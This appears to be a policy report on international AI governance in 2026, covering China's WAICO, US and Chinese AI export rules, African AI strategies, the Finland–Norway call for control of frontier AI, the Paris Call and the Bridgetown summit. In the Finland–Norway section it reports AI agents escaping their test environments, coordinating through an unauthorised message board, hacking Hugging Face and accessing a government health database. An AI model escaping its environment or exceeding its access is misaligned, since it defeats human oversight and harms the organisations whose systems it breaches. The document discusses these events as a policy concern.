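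"Controllable" can also mean controlled by the state. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that China's stress on sovereignty frees governments from human rights law and helps to legitimise state control of information. *Development under control*, from Belarus's state newspaper SB News, welcomes WAICO as a step towards fair control of AI "for human safety". Belarus jails government critics, so its citizens have reason to ask whom that control would protect.

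### The American offer

The United States is selling a competing package. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies can propose bundles of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications for fields such as health, education and farming. Federal agencies can help finance the exports with loans and guarantees. One stated purpose is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries.

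Each bundle must include measures to secure the models and comply with American export controls. These terms protect the technology and restrict who can obtain it, but they do not require a developer to show that an AI tutor teaches accurately in Hausa or that a frontier model cannot help someone make a pathogen.

The terms of access to American AI have also changed often. Blablová cites short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and new reviews of frontier models before release, and thinks these changes may make China look like the more predictable partner. Some of the reviews could improve safety, so a government may seem unreliable to customers because it is taking frontier risk seriously.

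China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises the contrast Beijing draws between its own open and inclusive approach and an American one based on export controls. The contrast leaves out the chips, cloud services and finance that Washington is offering, and it has become harder to maintain since China drafted its own controls in October.

### China's draft export controls

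On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would treat the main ways of supplying AI differently:

| How a foreign ministry might get Chinese AI | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
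| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| New open-source exports of listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| A restricted model deployed overseas | Covered |

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and named preventing misuse as one aim. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

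Under the draft, a health ministry in Ethiopia could still use a model on a supplier's servers, which is the easiest option but also the easiest for the supplier to cut off. Running a restricted model in the ministry's own data centre could require Beijing's approval. China would then hold some of the same power over its customers that it criticises the United States for using.

The export licences could improve safety if officials denied them to models that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Officials could just as easily use the licences to reward friendly governments. Publishing the criteria would help buyers tell how the licences were being used.

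### Does competition lower safety standards?

A country that can get AI from either the United States or China can avoid one supplier's conditions by choosing the other. Neither supplier now makes its offer depend on broad safety obligations, so there is little for competition to weaken, but the rivalry discourages both from adding any.

Competition through open-weight models creates a frontier risk because users can remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if a dangerous ability is discovered later. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She also sees an opportunity for WAICO to make the wider spread of Chinese models safer by encouraging stricter tests.

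Open weights have an advantage for near-term safety. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model can test it on local cases and keep using the version it tested. Schools in Sierra Leone could not do this when Google replaced the model behind their tutor halfway through a trial. A buyer can also ask an American supplier for a fixed version, and a free Chinese alternative makes that request harder to refuse.

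Small countries would do even better by making their demands jointly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test in local languages costs a supplier $2 million, and that selling to one health ministry earns it $1 million before that cost. No supplier would pay for the test to win that one sale. If five ministries required the same test and accepted one another's results, the sales would earn $5 million, and a supplier that refused to test would lose them all to its rival. Chatham House recommends common evaluation methods of this kind partly because they would spare companies from repeating tests in each country.

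Such pressure would have little effect on frontier releases, because the countries that most need AI account for a small part of developers' revenue.

### What recipients want from it

The governments that joined WAICO mostly treat it as a development opportunity. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to the signing, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Togo's digital minister and Brunei's minister for transport and communications signed two weeks later. This choice of ministers is consistent with seeing AI as a matter of growth and public services. The RCC welcomed WAICO as a step towards rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity.

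Sun and Zhou stress that WAICO members remain free to work with others, and several already do, so joining does not mean siding with China on everything. Brazil endorsed the Trusted AI Commons at India's summit five months before it signed in Shanghai. Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Seoul ministers' statement on frontier risks. Serbia is a candidate for membership of the EU, whose AI law is among the strictest in the world. Caster wants European governments to watch which countries follow Serbia into WAICO.

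In his Shanghai speech, Guterres called for common approaches to testing and risk management as well as help for developing countries, and said that nobody should give a child an AI system before it has been proved safe. WAICO's Council can set up a working group on this. Indonesia and Kenya would be natural countries to propose it, since they have already signed up to stronger language on safety than WAICO's founders chose.

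## Calls to control frontier AI and the replies of developing countries, September to November 2026

The presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, whose governments had joined China's WAICO about two months earlier, signed an appeal by Finland and Norway to keep frontier AI under human control. They evidently saw no conflict between getting more AI and limiting it. Leaders of several other developing countries were warier when they spoke at the UN that week. In November Barbados co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety, where its prime minister demanded the right to switch off any model her country buys.

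### African positions before September

Iluobe and Selvan's study of African governments provides a baseline for these reactions because it uses documents available by mid-2026. Besides the fourteen strategies described earlier, it covers 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. Iluobe and Selvan considered sorting the texts by computer, but scored them all by hand because there were too few and they varied too much in type, length and language.

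For each strategy, they judged the tone, how much it emphasized development, how prominent safety and risk were, and how specific the government was about who would carry out the plan and check progress. They sorted governments' speeches into three groups. "Development champions" talk mainly about growth, "governance advocates" give more weight to rules and ethics, and "strategic balancers" combine large ambitions with real attention to risk.

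All fourteen strategies scored high on development, but their safety scores ranged from low to high. A government can stress development and still write a good deal about safety, as Morocco and Nigeria did. The scores cannot show whether the governments keenest on development write least about safety, because the development scores do not vary.

The speeches contain one hint of a trade-off between development and safety. Morocco's speeches are the only ones that scored medium on development and the only ones that scored high on safety. Evidence from one country is weak, especially as Morocco's strategy scored high on both.

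Nearly all the safety content concerns near-term harms, so the scores are weak evidence of whether development displaces frontier safety. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal way to assess and classify risks, and Kenya's covers job losses and the power of technology platforms. The African Union's continental strategy scored medium-high on safety and states that regulation is needed, but it contains little on frontier risks.

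The scores also depend on two people's judgement, and some of the categories are too broad to separate one document from another. Thirteen of the fourteen strategies were marked "substantive" for detail. Iluobe and Selvan scored Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety, but in their discussion they group Ethiopia with countries that concentrate on adoption. They also warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out.

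One explanation for the neglect of frontier risk is the argument that safety is a luxury for poor countries. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu went further in 2025, saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks common access to electricity. Waiting would postpone AI's benefits along with its risks. Iluobe and Selvan also offer a more political explanation. Disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims, sometimes including the politicians themselves, while concentrated power is harder to see and to address through policy.

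They also argue that waiting narrows a government's later choices, because contracts, infrastructure and standards are hard to change once they are in place. This argument is convincing for systems that a government buys but less so for frontier models, because a ministry that wants to act early needs a body to join, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

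### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an initiative for governments to join. A series of break-ins by AI systems had made control of frontier AI urgent. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after the launch, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

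In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
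- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The last request revives the work on risk thresholds that ministers began in Seoul and then dropped. The leaders mention benefits mainly as a condition on how governments pursue safety. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

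Norwegian experts were unimpressed by the appeal. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Professor Morten Goodwin as saying that it had no real power. His criticism is fair, since testing becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, did not sign the appeal at launch.

Støre and Stubb's call was first signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The count had reached 21 countries a day later (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) and 32 by 20 November (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

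Three of the 20 launch countries clearly belong to the Global South: Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Türkiye is a borderline case. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich, but they negotiate at the UN as members of the Group of 77. No Latin American, Caribbean or low-income country signed at the launch.

The ten countries whose speeches Iluobe and Selvan scored allow a small check on their method:

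| Country | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches | Signed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | No |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Yes |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Yes |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | No |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | No |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | No |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | No |
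| Zambia | Low | Low | No |
| Uganda | Not scored | Low | No |

Kenya and South Africa are two of the three governance advocates, along with Morocco. If two of the ten countries had signed at random, the chance that both would be governance advocates is one in fifteen (3/10 × 2/9). With numbers this small it could be luck, but it suggests that the hand scoring reflects a real difference between the countries.

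Speeches were also a better guide than strategies to which countries would sign. Nigeria's and Ethiopia's strategies both scored higher on safety than South Africa's, but of the three only South Africa signed. A likely reason is that officials and consultants write much of a strategy, while the leaders who give the speeches also decide what to sign.

### Replies at the General Assembly and the Security Council

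The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's general debate, up from five four years earlier. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to cooperate. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

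Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements from eleven governments. A line or two from each is too little to show how common a view was, but the selection covers a wide range of arguments. Nine of the eleven fall into three groups:

| Argument | Who made it | What it would mean for controls on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every country should help write the rules | Barbados, DR Congo, South Africa, Türkiye | A process open to all states, perhaps ending in a treaty |
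| Poorer countries must not lose access | Bangladesh, DR Congo, Pakistan | Controls that come with technology and training |
| Each country should choose its own path | Argentina, India, Nigeria | Few common limits |

**Who writes the rules.** Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for AI, because AI will affect them all. At the Security Council, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, rejected a future in which developing countries are "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to these countries receiving their safety standards from abroad. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, which goes well beyond the call his foreign minister had signed.

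This argument is a fair complaint about who decides on controls, and it is compatible with strict ones. António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). But including more countries does not by itself make AI models safer, and a process that waits for all 193 UN members to agree could easily fall behind the technology.

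South Africa and DR Congo also mentioned their minerals, which hints that they would trade raw materials for a say in the rules and a share of the industry. DR Congo named cobalt, but because cobalt goes mainly into batteries, it would give the country only modest influence over companies that train frontier models.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI development seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Developing countries have made much the same complaint about nuclear export controls for decades.

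The strength of Dar's objection depends on how governments would slow development. If they required a handful of companies to test each new model before release, Pakistan would get that model some months later, at the same time as everyone else. If they restricted chip sales, Pakistan could lose computing power it needs for ordinary purposes, while the leading companies kept what they had. The call that Finland and Norway wrote includes testing of this kind but no restrictions on chip sales.

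How harmful a delay seems to a government also depends on which promise about AI it believes. If AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade, as in the World Bank's headline, a six-month pause would mean losing five years of ordinary progress. Dunya News sets that claim beside an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, under the right conditions. If that gain arrived evenly, a six-month delay would leave output about 0.2 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The real loss would probably be smaller, because schools and clinics could keep using existing models. An inflated promise of development can therefore weaken support for safety, even unintentionally, by making caution look far more harmful than it is.

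Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said that week, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its uses in health, education, farming and government. Nigeria had signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks in 2024 and endorsed India's Trusted AI Commons in February 2026, so its government may object less to testing than to discussions that begin with catastrophic risks.

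India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. India has more at stake than most developing countries because Indian companies build models that international limits might one day cover.

President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulating AI in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Two months later, Mottley took almost the opposite position, demanding that developers pay when their agents cause damage. Both lead countries routinely classed as part of the Global South.

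### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together around a more detailed text, usually known as the Paris Call. It was devoted entirely to safety, although organisers had dropped the safety panels from the Paris summit of February 2025.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut down the models they control, even during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

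The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It sets no deadlines or penalties, and developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch list of 10 November includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

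The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states on the day of the signing. The Dutch list had nine a day later, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Sierra Leone was the only poor country among the nine. Google had changed the model behind its AI tutor midway through the school trial in Sierra Leone described earlier, so officials in Freetown have a recent example of how little control customers have over the AI they use.

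A frontier safety measure in the Paris Call could also help a development project in Sierra Leone, without any side payment. If developers and testing institutes publish comparable test results, the country's education ministry can read them before it buys a model and would not need to run every test itself.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris signing, Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers excluded military uses of AI, as they had at the Global Dialogue, and planned no negotiated outcome.

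Guterres used the summit to propose an AI risk management framework. allAfrica lists six parts. Guterres did not explain them in detail, so the examples below are only illustrations of how each might affect a health ministry that buys an AI adviser for its clinics:

| Part of the framework | What it might mean for the ministry |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The tool has the same minimum protections as in other countries |
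| Common approaches to testing | The ministry can rely on a test from a neighbouring country |
| Clear safeguards and standards | A written rule states which advice needs a clinician's approval |
| Basic transparency requirements | The supplier gives notice before it changes the model |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Outside experts check the underlying model for dangerous abilities |
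| Support for every country | The ministry gets money and training to do its share |

Only the fifth part is specifically about frontier models. The others, including the sixth, on capacity-building, would apply equally to an ordinary chatbot.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described a set of common methods that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues. No parliament would have to ratify the framework, and no one could penalise a country for ignoring it. This makes it easier to start, given American hostility to global governance, and a small state could write parts of it into its purchasing contracts straight away. But because the framework would not be binding, a developer in California would have to submit to independent evaluation only if the American authorities, or a customer it wanted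 to keep, insisted.

Guterres asked governments to agree on the framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to that deadline.

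### Six response teams

Many countries would struggle to use such a framework even if they adopted it. Incident response teams contain cyberattacks, restore affected systems and warn other possible targets. Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 of these teams, while low-income countries have six. The population of high-income countries is only roughly twice that of low-income countries.

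The comparison is an output measure because it counts teams without measuring their size or skill. A ministry could add a seventh team in name only. But if low-income countries have only six teams among them, most have none. In a country without a team, an agent that broke into a government database might go unnoticed for a long time, and nobody would send other countries the incident report that Finland and Norway want countries to share.

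The strongest case for treating capacity as part of safety is that a response team already protects a country from ordinary criminals and would be among the first to see an AI system misbehave, wherever the system's developer is based.

### Testing in local languages

Language is another area where local capacity could improve safety elsewhere. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Countries that test AI in their own languages can find these weaknesses.

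Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry puts the same 300 health questions to a chatbot in English and in Barbadian creole, and nurses mark three of the English answers and 18 of the creole ones as unsafe. A developer that tested only in English would find an error rate of 1 per cent, while patients who write in creole would face one of 6 per cent. A few nurses could do the marking in about a week, but a developer abroad might not employ anyone able to do it.

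Iluobe and Selvan cite similar findings by Ireri and colleagues, who concluded that safety evaluations done elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. Local tests would also matter outside Africa and the Caribbean, because a criminal anywhere can use translation software to exploit a language in which a model's safeguards are weak. Testers in Bridgetown or Nairobi may be best placed to find these weaknesses.

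### Mottley's condition of sale

When asked at the summit, Mottley agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said.

These remedies suit different accidents. If a hospital's AI adviser started giving dangerous advice after an update, the government could use a cut-off right to stop it the same day. If an agent on a foreign server attacked a bank, Barbados might have no contract to end or connection to cut, so compensation would be more useful. Neither right would help much with an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, which staff can turn off themselves.

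A switch also helps only those who can manage without the service. A hospital that had closed its telephone advice line because the chatbot was cheaper would hesitate to use the switch, so ministries would have to pay to keep some older system running.

In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models. Mottley wants buyers to have that ability too, which matters when a company has commercial reasons to leave a faulty model running. But Barbados has little bargaining power. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a supplier could refuse the condition and lose very little.

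Macron, speaking by video, suggested a way round this by arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. If a few large economies imposed such a rule, small ones could copy it at little risk. Macron and Mottley would place most of the checkable duties on the companies that sell the technology, whereas the nuclear bargain placed them on the countries that received it. That makes more sense for AI, because nearly all the dangerous capabilities come from the sellers.

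### Mutual support or capacity-building under a new name?

The summit's main outcome was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power.

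Much of this would have fitted into the New Delhi summit or WAICO's list of priorities. Engineers could use a regional pool of computing power to test models for dangerous behaviour or to build shopping apps. A sceptic might conclude that developing countries are still asking for computing power and have only adopted the word "safety" because donors now respond to it. Companies have a similar incentive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and then called for it to spread faster in the Global South.

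The sceptic's account leaves out several of the demands. A government does not need a cut-off right, developer liability or independent evaluation of advanced models to get more chips, and one interested only in access would have avoided demands that might deter suppliers. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had taken up the Finnish and Norwegian call.

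Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a government that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. This is the mutual support argument in its plainest form, and she made it as a head of government from the Global South while asking for duties on sellers.

It is harder to tell whether the wish for benefits produced the wish for safety. The summer's break-ins would have alarmed even a government with no plans for AI, and they explain the timing better than any development strategy. The UN also co-hosted the summit, and Guterres wrote its central proposal. Kenya is better evidence of a lasting interest. It signed the Seoul ministers' warning in 2024, two years before the break-ins, and has pursued AI for development throughout.

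Spending will be more revealing than any of these texts. Gill had expected pledges as well as calls to action, but Xinhua's account of the Call to Action contains no sums or dates, and Guterres's proposed capacity fund still has no named donors. If donors pay for a regional pool of processors, they could reserve a share of its time for safety tests and publish the results. They could also pay for response teams in the low-income countries that have none, which would cost far less than the processors.

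Governments have several chances to agree on this before Guterres's deadline. The Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027, and the Swiss summit follows on 21 and 22 June. Britain has promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency that year and wants a single set of global principles and standards. Barbados is not in the G20, so Mottley would need South Africa or another member to propose her condition of sale there.
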